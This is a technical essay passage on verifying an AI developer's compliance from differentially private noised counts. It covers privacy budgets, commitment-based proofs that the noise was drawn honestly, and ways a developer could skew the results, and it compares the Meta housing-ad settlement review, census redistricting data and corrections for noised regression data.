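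The average of 0.6 understates the harm to a developer with long-running services. One exact check could expose all of them, and the developer has a 45 percent chance of at least one such check over five years. Formally, the guarantee holds only with a δ of about 0.45 for those services and about 0.01 for a job that runs in a single month. Both are far above the usual δ of one in a million.

A stricter threshold makes these disclosures much rarer. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the expected number of disclosures falls to 0.06 and the chance of any falls to 6 percent, while the smallest violation that the verifier can reliably catch in one month rises only from 31 jobs to 37. The exact check could also run inside the sealed environment and release only whether the developer complied. If the check is reliable, a compliant developer then loses no further privacy from a false alarm. The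 noisy screen would still be useful if the exact check involves re-running jobs, because that would be too expensive to do every month.

### When the budget runs out

Once the budget is used up, the verifier has to stop, persuade the developer to accept more leakage, or negotiate a new agreement. With Gaussian noise, the extra leakage from continuing can be modest. Five more years of monthly counts with the same noise would raise the total μ from 1 to 1.41, and an observer's best chance of correctly guessing a fact about one long-running service from 69 to 76 percent. A developer might accept that, but it could also refuse for innocent reasons, so the verifier could infer little from a refusal.

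A developer that plans a violation can wait until the privacy budget runs out. It knows the noise settings and can work out exactly when that will happen, so the verifier can't conceal the date. If the developer wants to do one large forbidden training run, the only drawback of waiting is the delay, although that may be serious if its rivals are advancing quickly.

The parties could avoid an end date by making each five-year budget smaller than the last. If the permitted sum of μ² were one half in the first period, one quarter in the second, and so on, the total would never exceed 1. The smallest one-off violation detectable from a monthly count would then rise from about 44 jobs in the first period to 123 in the fourth. This removes the sudden gap in inspections, but a party that waits could still hide a larger violation.

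A better fallback would be the exact verdict that protects only compliant developers. If the checks are accurate, it causes a compliant developer no privacy loss, so the verifier can keep asking for it after the budget for noised figures runs out. The parties would have to agree on this fallback at the start, because a developer that planned to cheat would have a strong reason to reject it later.

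## Who draws the noise, and how to prove it was drawn honestly

All the detection rates so far assume the noise is drawn honestly. But a developer who draws it could lower the result and blame chance, and a verifier who draws it could subtract it from the result. Letting the verifier check the developer's random bits afterwards doesn't help, because the bits reveal the noise. *Trust but Verify* (2021) explains this problem for data queries about mobility services.

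A verifier that controls the noise could also frame a compliant developer. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024) warn in *Confidential-DPproof* that an auditor who picks the randomness can bias a computation and blame the party under audit.

A verifier can't detect a dishonest draw from the released figures. At the hypothetical facility, with perfect screening and ε = 1, a compliant developer's releases are Laplace noise around zero. A developer with 500 forbidden jobs could ignore its records and release noise from the same distribution every month, and no statistical test of those figures could distinguish the two developers.

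### Redrawing until the result passes

Approved software that always draws noise correctly is not enough if the developer can run it repeatedly and send only the result it likes. If each draw misses a violation with probability β, the chance that at least one of n draws passes is

1 − (1 − β)^n.

| Draws | Chance of passing if each draw catches the violation 95% of the time | Chance of passing if each draw catches it 99.9% of the time |
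|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 14 | 51% | 1.4% |
| 90 | 99% | 8.6% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 63% |

A violation that the verifier would catch 95 percent of the time on a single draw is therefore more likely than not to pass at least once in 14 draws. These figures and the others for the facility in this section are new calculations.

Redrawing works less well for large violations, because very low Laplace draws are exponentially rare. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a developer that drew a billion times could probably hide 24 forbidden jobs at ε = 1 and 240 at ε = 0.1, but not thousands. A developer that can choose the noise directly has no such limit.

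*Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) analyses the same weakness in systems where many people each add noise to their own data. If participants can see their reports before fixing their randomness, they can keep generating valid reports and submit a favourable one. A proof that the submitted report was computed correctly doesn't prevent this, because the discarded reports were computed correctly too.

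### A draw that neither side controls

The developer and the verifier could each draw some noise and add the two numbers together. *Computational Differential Privacy from Lattice-based Cryptography* (2017) describes such a scheme for smart electricity meters. Each meter adds the difference between two random numbers from a Gamma distribution, and the shares sum to Laplace noise. This can work among many mostly honest parties, but it fails with one developer and one verifier, because the verifier can subtract its own share and the developer can choose a share that cancels out its violation.

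The two sides can instead combine their random inputs before turning them into noise. Shamsabadi and colleagues use a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope: it hides a value but prevents the sender from changing it later. Applied to an inspection, their procedure has three steps:

1. The developer picks a random key k and sends the verifier a commitment to it.
2. The verifier replies with a random value r.
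3. The developer computes the seed s = k ⊕ r, which flips each bit of k wherever r has a 1, and derives all the noise from s by a public algorithm.

The seed is uniformly random if either side chose its value at random. The developer commits to k before it learns r, so it can't adapt k to r. The verifier can't compute the seed because it doesn't know k.

The developer still has to prove that it used this seed. VerDP, which Narayan and colleagues published in 2015, was an early system for proving the results of private queries. Repetto and colleagues describe it as a way to show that a differentially private query was evaluated correctly without revealing the data. But a comparison in *VDDP* (Sun and He, 2025) lists VerDP's query language, VFuzz, as proving that the data is authentic and that the fixed steps of the calculation were done correctly, but not that the noise came from the right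 distribution. By that account, VerDP would detect that a developer had added up its records wrongly, but could miss that it had chosen noise to get the result it wanted.

### Verifiable differential privacy, step by step

Biswas and Cormode close this gap for counts by building the noise from coin flips. Their method uses Pedersen commitments, which have the form

Com(x, r) = g^x × h^r,

where x is the hidden value, r is a random number that masks it, and g and h are public elements of a mathematical group. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, so the verifier can add up numbers it can't see. For the facility's monthly count, the protocol works as follows:

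1. The developer commits to a mark for every job, 1 if it broke the rule and 0 if it complied. It also gives a zero-knowledge proof that each mark is 0 or 1. Otherwise, it could enter −500 for one job and cancel out 500 violations.
2. The developer picks n private bits, commits to them, and proves that each is 0 or 1.
3. The two sides toss n public coins. For each coin, both sides commit to a random number, reveal it, and add the two numbers in modular arithmetic. The coin is 0 if the result falls in the lower half of the range and 1 if it falls in the upper half.
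4. The developer flips each private bit whose public coin is 1 and leaves the others unchanged.
5. The developer sends the sum of all the marks and adjusted bits, along with the matching combination of masking numbers.
6. The verifier adjusts the commitments in the same way and multiplies them together. The result must equal a commitment to the total the developer sent.

In the last step, the verifier turns a commitment to a bit v into a commitment to 1 − v, without needing to know v, by dividing Com(1, 0) by the original commitment.

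Suppose there are 12 forbidden jobs and four coins. The private bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and the public coins are 0, 1, 1, 0, so the adjusted bits are 1, 1, 0, 1. These add 3 to the count, so the developer sends 15. Four fair coins add 2 on average, so the verifier subtracts 2 and gets a noised count of 13.

Each adjusted bit is fair as long as the public coin is fair, even if the developer set all its private bits to zero. Only the developer knows the private bits, so only it knows the noise. The sum of the adjusted bits follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √n/2.

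### How much noise, and at what cost

Biswas and Cormode use the formula

ε = 10 × √(ln(2/δ) / n).

For ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, the formula gives 1,451 coins. The noise then has a standard deviation of 19 jobs, and a violation must include about 76 forbidden jobs for the verifier to detect it 95 percent of the time with a 1 percent false alarm rate. This is far more noise than needed here. Comparing the binomial probabilities directly shows that 100 coins are enough, which lowers the standard deviation to 5 jobs and the smallest detectable violation to 21.

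The computing time is short. In a test with a million records and 262,144 coins, creating the proofs for the private bits took 6.6 seconds, checking them took 6.7, and tossing the public coins took 5.0. The remaining steps took under half a second. These times exclude network communication. The paper gives ε as 0.88 for this number of coins, but its formula gives about 0.054. At the same speed, proving and checking the facility's 10,000 marks and 100 coins would take about half a second.

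Sun and He criticise the binomial method for taking more than 30 minutes at ε = 0.001 with a δ of one in ten billion. Their own method proves that the noise came from a discrete Laplace distribution, which takes only whole-number values, and they report that it creates proofs between 50 and 4,000,000 times faster. The largest gains come at very small values of ε and hardly matter for the facility, where ε = 0.001 would mean Laplace noise with a scale of 1,000 jobs. For an inspection at ε = 1, the main benefit is smaller noise, which means the verifier needs only seven forbidden jobs instead of 21.

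Other statistics need different proofs. Biswas and Cormode expected the exponential mechanism, suggested earlier for picking out the worst months, to be difficult to verify because its probabilities depend on the private data. *Verifiable Exponential Mechanism for Median Estimation* (2025) addresses this problem for the median, which a verifier might want for job sizes.

### What unlimited computing power would change

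The protocol's guarantees depend on both sides having limited computing power. An honest developer always passes the check. A dishonest developer can send a false total only by opening a commitment to a value other than the one committed. That requires solving the discrete logarithm problem, which is believed to be infeasible for ordinary computers in a well-chosen group. A verifier with limited computing power learns only the noised total from the messages.

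Biswas and Cormode prove that a protocol with a fixed number of rounds can protect the verifier from a developer with unlimited computing power, or the developer from a verifier with unlimited computing power, but not both. If two parties could produce a fair coin toss whose result only one of them knew, that party could reveal it, and they would have a fair public coin toss. But Haitner and Omri had already proved that without one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, one of the parties can always push some outcome of a public coin toss to a probability of nearly 71 percent. If the developer could do this for each of 100 coins, it could lower the reported count by about 21 jobs on average.

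The weakness of Pedersen commitments is easier to accept in an arms-control-style agreement, because a developer could exploit it only by breaking the mathematics during the inspection, while it could still change the result. Every commitment is consistent with every possible value, given a suitable masking number, so a verifier that stored the commitments for decades and then acquired a quantum computer still couldn't read the marks from them.

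### Walking away after seeing the result

The developer learns the noised total before the verifier does, so it can stop the protocol when it dislikes the outcome. Biswas and Cormode don't count this as a breach of security, because the other side notices immediately and ignores the output. That is reasonable if the parties treat a missing result as suspicious. If they restart with new coins instead, each stop gives the developer another draw of the noise. Allowing one restart lowers the detection probability from 95 to 90 percent, and allowing three lowers it to 81 percent.

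A result by Cleve shows that two parties can't jointly toss a perfectly fair coin if either may quit early. Past work on joint noise avoided this problem by assuming an honest majority. According to Biswas and Cormode, a 2006 scheme by Dwork and colleagues lets several servers compute a noised figure together, as long as no more than a third of them are dishonest. An inspection has only two sides, and either could be dishonest, so it can't rely on an honest majority.

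Once the developer has committed to its bits and the two sides have tossed the coins, the total is fixed. After a crash, the developer should have to send that same total, without new draws. This rule removes most of the danger from genuine crashes. The developer could still refuse permanently, but the verifier would see the refusal and could begin the agreed investigation. The developer would need secure backups of its private bits, since losing them would look the same as a refusal.

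The alternative is to hide the result from the developer until it has been sent. Sun, Imola and He describe Verity, a system that does this for randomised response. The server sends encrypted randomness, and the participant computes a noised answer without being able to read it. The computation takes more than 20 minutes on each side, which is far too slow for collecting answers from millions of phones but would be acceptable for a monthly inspection. The larger drawback is that Verity handles only yes-or-no answers, and reversing the verdict at random is a poor way to protect a count.

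Sun and colleagues also ask how much damage participants can do if they must commit to their randomness but may withhold reports they dislike. For three methods of counting people in k categories, the worst-case damage is √k times smaller than if participants could send anything, or ten times smaller with 100 categories. Their proofs take under half a second per participant. This could help if hundreds of small facilities each reported their own noised data, but it doesn't solve the problem for one large developer that can withhold the only report.

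### Proofs for model training, and which parts carry over

Most recent work concerns a different use of noise. A company training a model on personal data can add noise at every step so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. The noise makes the model less accurate, which gives the company a reason to skip it. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove in zero knowledge that a whole training run followed the rules. *VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) proves each step separately and folds the proofs into one. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) changes the training method so that the verifier has less to check. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptographic proof with a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor described earlier.

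| Work | What the verifier relies on | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shamsabadi and colleagues | One proof for the whole training run | About 100 hours for a small image classifier |
| Abdolmaleki and colleagues | A combined proof covering every step | 2–5 milliseconds to check a proof of 3–4 kilobytes; the time to create it grows with the number of samples |
| Bell and colleagues | A proof that a simpler model is close to the best solution and has the right noise | 3 hours on a laptop |
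| Ge and colleagues | Noise from protected hardware, with random checks on the other chips | 4.4–14.9% more time when training language models |

The long running times come mainly from the training calculations, so they are a poor guide to how long it takes to verify the noise in a single inspection result. Bell and colleagues report that verifying one draw of Gaussian noise takes about a quarter as long as verifying one gradient, the calculation of how a training example should change the model. Their 3-hour test was on the scale of MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images. If it verified one gradient per image, verifying a single Gaussian draw took at most about a twentieth of a second, and a monthly count needs only one draw.

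An inspection can use the jointly chosen seed as it is, along with the proof that a public formula turned the seed into Gaussian noise. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tie the seed to a particular training step, which stops participants from trying many seeds. An inspection could likewise tie it to the facility, the month and the statistic. Small proofs that anyone can check would also help an agreement with many member states. Bell and colleagues' method allows public checking in principle, but the software they tested doesn't provide it.

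Random spot checks are not enough to prove that the noise was drawn honestly. Ge and colleagues leave most of the work to ordinary graphics chips and have the protected processor recompute a sample of it to catch frequent cheating. They accept that up to about 50 false steps in a run might go undetected, because in their tests that few gave the cheater little or no benefit. But an inspection releases one figure a month, so a single false draw is enough to hide a violation.

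The protected processor could still be useful for adding up 10,000 marks and drawing one random number, which would take almost no time. Running all of the training inside it is much slower, and Ge and colleagues found that this took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long for language models. The two sides would have to trust the processor's manufacturer, and a state that keeps the processor in its own building for years could try to break into it. Cankaya's sealed environment avoids relying on one machine by comparing the outputs of both sides' computers. With noise, those computers would have to use the same secret draw, because independent draws would make their outputs differ even if neither computer had been tampered with.

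Testing the noise software from outside can miss a backdoor, so a proof is still needed. Bell and colleagues show that a trainer can hide a backdoor that reveals the training data only to someone who submits a valid digital signature, so nobody without the signing key could find it by trying other inputs. Sun and He describe similar backdoors in software libraries for differential privacy. A developer that ran noise software supplied by the verifier would face the same danger, because the software could draw noise that looked random to everyone except the verifier.

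Repetto and colleagues' proofs for PAC privacy are closer to the inspection case, because they cover statistics such as the average or median of selected records. The server first proves that it calculated the noise level correctly, and publishes only a hash of that level. It then proves that it used that noise level in the released figure. The proofs rely on hash functions instead of discrete logarithms, which should protect them against quantum computers. Repetto and colleagues report the computation required in simulated processor cycles instead of seconds, and conclude that the method is feasible for small and medium-sized applications.

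Their implementation has the verifier supply the random number behind the noise, which would be a weakness in an inspection because the verifier could work out the true count. Suppose the true count is 12 in two consecutive months and the secret standard deviation is 4. If the verifier sends 0.5 the first month and −1 the next, it receives 14 and then 8. The random numbers differ by 1.5 and the releases by 6, so the standard deviation must be 4 and the count must be 12. A jointly chosen seed would prevent this. Repetto and colleagues suggest generating the randomness inside the proof if the verifier might cheat, but then the developer must not be able to try several versions.

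### Honest noise on incomplete records

All these proofs start from records that someone has already committed to. Abdolmaleki and colleagues' proofs, for example, show that training used only the declared dataset. If a developer leaves 31 forbidden jobs out of its commitments and adds honestly drawn noise to the rest, every proof will be valid, and the verifier will flag the facility only as often as it would flag a compliant one.

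Biswas and Cormode's protocol protects against missing data in the setting they designed it for. Each person publishes a commitment to their own data, so a server that dropped someone's answer would fail the final check. A facility's outside customers could likewise publish commitments to their jobs. But the developer's own secret projects have no outside customer, and a customer that took part in a violation would have no reason to report it.

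*Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity* (2024) uses digital signatures to show that data came from an approved source. At an AI facility, the signatures could come from the second processors that some proposals would seal in with the chips. The hashes from Cankaya's network taps could serve a similar purpose. Suppose the taps recorded all 10,031 jobs, including the 31 that the developer left out. If the verifier picked 100 of them at random and asked for the matching commitments, it would have a 27 percent chance of finding at least one missing job, or 96 percent with 1,000 picks. These checks would use little or none of the privacy budget, because the developer could show that a commitment exists without revealing whether the job broke the rule.

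The marks can also be wrong. A proof that each mark is 0 or 1 doesn't show that the developer screened the job honestly, so the verifier would still need to re-run some jobs in the sealed environment. Jobs run on undeclared machines would leave no commitment or hash, so the verifier would have to find those machines by other means, such as satellite images or electricity records.

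## What happened when regulators and researchers worked with noised figures

A US housing case is probably the closest practical parallel to an inspection that relies on noised figures. From 2023, the consulting firm Guidehouse checked every four months whether Meta had met targets adopted by a court. The figures it checked contained differential privacy noise.

### The housing settlement

In June 2022, Meta settled a US Department of Justice claim that the targeting options Meta gave housing advertisers, and the way it chose who saw each advertisement, violated the Fair Housing Act. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would bring the audience that saw an advertisement closer to the audience eligible to see it.

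*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the VRS works. Advertisements compete in an auction each time a user could see one, and Meta bids on each advertiser's behalf. The VRS measures who has seen an advertisement so far, then raises or lowers the bids for it to correct the balance.

The settlement measures the imbalance by what it calls variance, which is unrelated to the variance of a random number. For each advertisement,

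variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|,

where the sum runs over the groups. A group's delivered share is its share of the advertisement's impressions, meaning the times it appeared on a screen. Its eligible share is its share of all the advertising impressions that the targeted users received in the previous 30 days.

Suppose four groups have eligible shares of 60, 20, 15 and 5 percent, and delivered shares of 66, 18, 12 and 4 percent. The differences are 6, 2, 3 and 1 points, and the variance is half their sum, or 6 percent. Meta would have to move 6 percent of the impressions from the first group to the other three to match the eligible audience.

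Coverage is the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance is at or below a threshold of 5 or 10 percent. The parties set eight coverage targets, one for each combination of characteristic (sex, or estimated race and ethnicity), threshold, and number of impressions (at least 300, or more than 1,000). The targets rose in three stages during 2023. For race and ethnicity at the 5 percent threshold, the target for advertisements with at least 300 impressions rose from 48.5 to 52.6 and then 56.8 percent. The final targets were to apply until the settlement's scheduled end on June 27, 2026.

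Meta doesn't record its users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and postal areas using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). To prevent anyone from working out the estimate for one user, it adds noise to the totals for each group, which affects the race and ethnicity results. The January 2023 agreement that set the coverage targets also provided for this noise, so Meta legally had to meet the targets on the noised figures rather than the exact ones.

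### Why the noise usually made Meta look worse

Guidehouse, the reviewer, tested the effect of the noise using invented users and advertisements. Meta processed them 30 times with noise, and Guidehouse processed them once without it. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (June 2023) reports that noise raised the average variance from 5.0 to 6.7 percent. Noise lowered average coverage from 54.2 to 32.9 percent at the 5 percent threshold, and from 96.0 to 85.3 percent at the 10 percent threshold.

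Results for single advertisements were unstable. One had a variance of 2.9 percent in one run and 26.3 percent in another, although the underlying data never changed. Coverage ranged only from 30.1 to 35.0 percent, because combining many advertisements averaged out the random errors. But it did not remove the bias, and all 30 runs were at least 19 percentage points below the noise-free figure.

The bias comes from the absolute values in the formula. Noise can make a group's share too high or too low, but either error adds to the variance if the true difference is zero. In a simplified case with two groups, suppose the noise on the difference between the shares is normal with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. This example and the other hypothetical ones below are new calculations.

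| True variance | Average variance with noise |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 15% | 15.0% |

Meta explained mathematically why the noise has more effect when the two audiences are similar. In the synthetic data, the lowest variance of any advertisement was 0.4 percent without noise, and the lowest 30-run average with noise was 3.3 percent. The highest figures were much closer, at 15.2 percent without noise and 16.3 percent with it.

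Coverage fell so far because many advertisements were close to the 5 percent threshold. Without noise, about 31 percent of advertisements had a variance within one percentage point of it, so even a small increase pushed many over.

In the first real reporting period, Meta's coverage for race and ethnicity at this threshold was 52.1 percent, 3.6 points above the target. In the synthetic test, the noise had lowered coverage by 21.3 points, so the test gave no reason to think that Meta had passed because of the noise. If the noise could also raise coverage by that much, a margin of 3.6 points would be meaningless.

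The 21.3 points are also a poor estimate of the effect on real advertisements. The first synthetic dataset had about 10,000 users, while those in the 2024 reports had around 10 million, and noise of a fixed size matters less when counts are larger. The table compares the first report with the three from 2024, using the 5 percent threshold and advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

| Reporting period | Race and ethnicity target | Meta's coverage | Margin | Effect of noise on coverage in synthetic data |
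|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2023 | 48.5% | 52.1% | 3.6 points | −21.3 points |
| September–December 2023 | 56.8% | 58.8% | 2.0 points | −1.3 points |
| January–April 2024 | 56.8% | 59.5% | 2.7 points | −3.4 points |
| May–August 2024 | 56.8% | 64.0% | 7.2 points | +0.6 points |

For the period missing from the table, May to August 2023, Guidehouse reported coverage of 57.6 percent against a target of 52.6. The narrowest margin for any of the eight targets in these five reports was 1.2 points, in late 2023, when Guidehouse found coverage of 81.3 percent at the 10 percent race and ethnicity threshold, against a target of 80.1.

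In early 2024, the noise's effect on synthetic data was larger than the margin in the real results. Guidehouse could still accept the result, but only because it knew the noise had lowered coverage.

The figures also contained sampling error, because Meta estimated each eligible audience from a sample of users. In the synthetic data for late 2023, sampling alone lowered race and ethnicity coverage from 61.3 to 58.3 percent, more than twice the effect of the noise. The method of estimating race could have an even larger effect. Meta assigned a user to a group if BISG gave that group a probability above 50 percent. In the June 2023 test, raising this cut-off to 60 percent lowered noise-free coverage from 54.2 to 12.9 percent. In the October 2024 test, the same change lowered it only from 53.5 to 52.2 percent.

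### Two ways the noise could help Meta

In June 2023, Meta said it did not expect noise to raise coverage on average. Guidehouse, the reviewer, had identified two exceptions by the time it issued its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) that October.

The effect of noise on coverage depends on how many advertisements lie on each side of the threshold. Noise can lower an individual advertisement's variance even though it raises the average. If 1,000 advertisements have variances just above 5 percent and 500 have variances just below, and noise moves a third of each group across, about 333 newly pass and 167 newly fail. Coverage rises, although the advertisements haven't changed.

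Guidehouse concluded that this did not happen in the real data. Its reason was that more advertisements had a variance just below each threshold than just above it. This is useful evidence, but the variances already contained noise, which could have moved some advertisements from above a threshold to below it before Guidehouse saw them.

The second exception arises because Meta set a count of impressions to zero if the noise made it negative. For small counts, this removes some of the negative error and keeps the positive error. A group that saw almost none of an advertisement can then appear to have seen more of it, which may lower the variance.

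The effect is larger if the procedure repeats. Suppose an advertisement gets 300 impressions over ten days and never reaches a group whose eligible share is 5.5 percent. All other groups are in proportion, so the true variance is 5.5 percent, which is above the 5 percent threshold. Each day, the platform adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 impressions to the missing group's count. If the platform leaves negative counts unchanged, the errors average zero, and the advertisement passes about 44 percent of the time. If it sets each negative daily count to zero, it adds about 12 false impressions over the ten days, and the advertisement passes about 99 percent of the time.

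Guidehouse's synthetic results for October 2024 show a much smaller effect, but it mostly favoured Meta:

| Synthetic advertisements | Variance threshold | Coverage without noise | Average coverage with noise | Range over 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 impressions | 5% | 53.48% | 54.06% | 53.87–54.30% |
| At least 300 impressions | 10% | 78.05% | 78.61% | 78.35–78.84% |
| More than 1,000 impressions | 5% | 56.62% | 56.80% | 56.44–57.16% |
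| More than 1,000 impressions | 10% | 78.27% | 78.51% | 78.33–78.76% |

In three of the four rows, coverage was higher with noise in every run. The increase was smaller for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, as one would expect if small counts caused it. The average variance for the first group also fell slightly, from 6.41 to 6.37 percent.

Guidehouse accepted the practice because the settlement defines impressions as displays of advertisements, which can't be negative, and because the literature on differential privacy recommends it. These reasons support the practice's legitimacy but don't show that its effect is small. The better reason to accept the verdict is that the synthetic increase was at most 0.6 points, while Meta's smallest real margin for race and ethnicity in that period was 3.7 points. The same increase would have been about half of the 1.2-point margin in late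 2023.

The same correction, setting negative counts to zero, could wrongly incriminate a compliant AI developer. In the earlier five-year example, the monthly count of forbidden jobs had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 7.7 jobs. A verifier that averaged all 60 releases could keep false alarms at 1 percent by flagging averages above 2.33 jobs. But if negative counts were set to zero before averaging, a facility with no forbidden jobs would report about 3.1 a month on average, and the verifier would flag it about 90 percent of the time.

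### What Guidehouse could check

For each housing advertisement, Meta gave Guidehouse the eligible and actual impressions by group, with a hashed identifier in place of the advertisement's name. Guidehouse recomputed the variances and coverage, and its results matched Meta's to a tenth of a point on all eight targets in all five reports. This agreement shows that Meta did the final arithmetic correctly, but it is little evidence that the impression counts were right, because Guidehouse used the counts Meta supplied.

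Guidehouse, the reviewer, had no individual records from the reporting periods. According to its October 2024 report, even Meta kept the full eligible audience only briefly before sampling from it, because of data storage limits. Guidehouse therefore tested Meta's software on synthetic data, where it knew the correct answers. Meta's race estimates were close to Guidehouse's, differing by at most 0.02 percent of any group in the 2024 tests.

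This kind of test can uncover real faults. While examining the synthetic results for late 2023, Meta discovered that its live system often drew smaller samples than requested. Between November 24 and December 31, only 73.2 percent of samples contained all the requested users. Meta replaced the faulty component in January 2024. According to the next report, Meta had also left out some housing advertisements that carried another label, such as credit or employment. Guidehouse added them back, and Meta still met every target.

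Guidehouse tested the worst case for doubtful data by counting every affected advertisement as failing both thresholds. In October 2024, this lowered race and ethnicity coverage at the 10 percent threshold from 83.8 to 83.0 percent, still above the target of 80.1. The test accounted for small samples and inconsistent impression counts, but not noise. Subtracting another 0.6 points, the amount noise added in the synthetic data, would leave about 82.4 percent, so Meta would still pass.

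Meta's evidence about noise was weaker. Meta added noise to synthetic and real advertisements, treated the resulting variances as the true ones, and then added noise again 100 times. Average variance rose and coverage fell. But this test measures the effect of a second round of noise, which can be very different from the effect of the first. In the two-group example with noise of 4 percentage points, suppose every advertisement has a true variance of 6 percent. Exact coverage at the 5 percent threshold is then zero. One round of noise raises it to about 40 percent and a second leaves it at about 40 percent, so Meta's test would show almost no effect even though noise had created all the coverage.

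Guidehouse's comparison with noise-free synthetic data avoids this problem, and it revealed the effect of small counts. It still depends on how closely the synthetic advertisements resemble the real ones. For the October 2024 report, Guidehouse based the synthetic ones partly on the variances that Meta had reported for an earlier period, so even the test data drew on noised figures.

Imana and colleagues are more critical of the arrangement. Meta proposed and pays the reviewer, Guidehouse, although the Justice Department had to consent. Guidehouse has no privileged access to Meta's internal data and runs no test advertisements, which limits its ability to verify the reported impressions independently. They add that the noise makes the data Guidehouse receives less accurate and further reduces its ability to verify them.

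The researchers did their own evaluation using only the tools available to an ordinary advertiser. They ran pairs of campaigns with the same advertisement, one with the VRS and one without. The VRS reduced variance, but the advertisements it adjusted reached fewer people and cost more per person reached. Guidehouse receives no information about costs, so it could not have found this by recomputing coverage.

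They also object to the choice of statistic, for two reasons that would remain if the noise were removed. Coverage counts impressions, so a platform can reduce variance by showing an advertisement repeatedly to the same people. It also gives an advertisement with 1,000 impressions the same weight as one with a million, so a platform could meet its targets by correcting mainly small advertisers.

### How far the parallel goes

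The noise in the Meta case protected users' estimated race, not Meta's trade secrets. Meta had no obvious need to hide its coverage from Guidehouse, and the public reports state that figure to a tenth of a percentage point. The case shows how noise that protects secrets about individuals affects a compliance statistic, but it doesn't test the harder conflict, in which the secret is the total that the verifier needs.

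Coverage also combines the results of many advertisements, so random errors largely cancel out. In the October 2024 test, the luckiest of the 30 runs gave coverage only 0.24 points above the average for the first row of the table. Meta would therefore have gained little by redrawing the noise until it got a favourable result. A cheat can gain much more by redrawing the noise on a single monthly count of forbidden jobs, so proof that the noise was drawn honestly matters more in an AI inspection.

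The two sides could turn to a court, and outsiders could buy advertisements and watch what happened. A verifier inspecting another state's AI facility would probably have neither advantage. It could still use synthetic records, as was done here, but the developer must not know which records are the test. Otherwise, the developer could process the test records honestly and run different software on its real jobs.

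### Census counts and electoral districts

Noised data also caused a dispute over US electoral districts. States use census counts to draw districts with nearly equal populations, and lawyers use them to check whether a district plan weakens the votes of a racial minority. For the 2020 census, the Census Bureau added noise to the counts for areas smaller than a state. It then adjusted the counts so that none were negative and those for smaller areas added up to the totals for larger ones.

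Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues studied trial files that the Census Bureau made from 2010 census data in *The Use of Differential Privacy for Census Data and Its Impact on Redistricting* (2021). They found that the Bureau's privacy procedure systematically undercounted people in racially and politically mixed precincts, and they warned that states would probably violate the "one person, one vote" standard as courts currently interpret it. The trial file with the weaker privacy guarantee had a total ε of 12.2. The Bureau later raised ε to 19.61 for the final redistricting data, which reduced the noise.

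Adjusting the counts can create a bias even if the original noise averages zero. Suppose one area has 100 residents from a particular group and nine other areas have none. If the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 5, setting negative counts to zero adds an average of about 18 people to the nine areas' combined count. If the procedure kept the total at 100 by subtracting all 18 from the first area, that area's average count would fall to 82. The Bureau's method was more sophisticated, but it had to satisfy similar constraints.

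Cohen, Duchin and colleagues (2021) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Census TopDown*. Working with reconstructed data for Texas, they found that the noise would not prevent states from drawing districts with tolerable population balance or analysts from detecting racially polarised voting. This is a pattern in which racial groups prefer different candidates, and it is an important part of many voting-rights cases.

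Much of the disagreement seems to come from how equal the districts must be. The average congressional district after the 2020 census had about 761,000 people. An error of 100 people is 0.013 percent of that, which hardly matters if the law allows a difference of several percent. But if a state tries to make its districts equal to within one person, the same error is 100 times the permitted difference. The bias against mixed precincts is a separate problem, because it could favour one group over another even if every district met the population standard.

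Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2024) returned to the question in *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods*, using the noisy counts from before the adjustments, which the Bureau had since released. They found these counts too noisy to use without a statistical model of the errors, especially for Hispanic and multiracial populations. The Bureau's adjustments reduced the noise and made the data about as accurate as data protected by the older method of swapping records between areas. Processing noised counts can therefore reduce the typical error while biasing the counts in particular places, and the user has to know which kind of error matters more.

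The 2021 study by Kenny and colleagues also found that analysts could still predict individuals' race and ethnicity accurately from the noised data. This is consistent with the differential privacy guarantee, which leaves general patterns visible, such as the racial make-up of a neighbourhood.

### Correcting for noise in the Facebook URLs dataset

Researchers who know the distribution of the noise can often correct for it. Evans and King (2023) show how in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, which deals with a Facebook dataset of more than 40 trillion noised values on how people viewed and shared web links. Even with this much data, an ordinary analysis can give the wrong answer, because more data reduces random error but doesn't remove the bias that noise causes in many calculations.

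A regression estimates how much one quantity changes with another. If the explanatory quantity contains noise, the estimated relationship is usually too weak. Suppose a verifier compares a facility's noised monthly compute with its exact electricity use, both measured in convenient units. The true compute figures have a statistical variance of 100, and electricity rises by one unit for each unit of compute. Noise with a variance of 100 doubles the apparent variation in compute and halves the estimated slope:

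1 × 100 / (100 + 100) = 0.5.

The verifier might wrongly conclude that half the electricity increase came from undeclared work, and a longer series of honestly reported figures would make it more confident in that conclusion.

To correct for noise in a single variable, the verifier subtracts the known noise variance from the observed variance of 200, which leaves 100, and multiplies the estimated slope by 200/100, giving a corrected slope of 1. Evans and King develop corrections for more complicated regressions with several noised variables, in which uncorrected noise can also exaggerate a relationship or reverse its sign. Correction removes the bias but increases the standard errors, so it can't recover all the lost precision.

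The correction works only if the stated noise variance is right. If the developer claimed a noise variance of 150 instead of 100, the verifier would calculate the true variance as only 50 and the slope as 2. The correction also assumes that nobody altered the noised figures afterwards, for example by setting negative values to zero.

### What an AI agreement could copy

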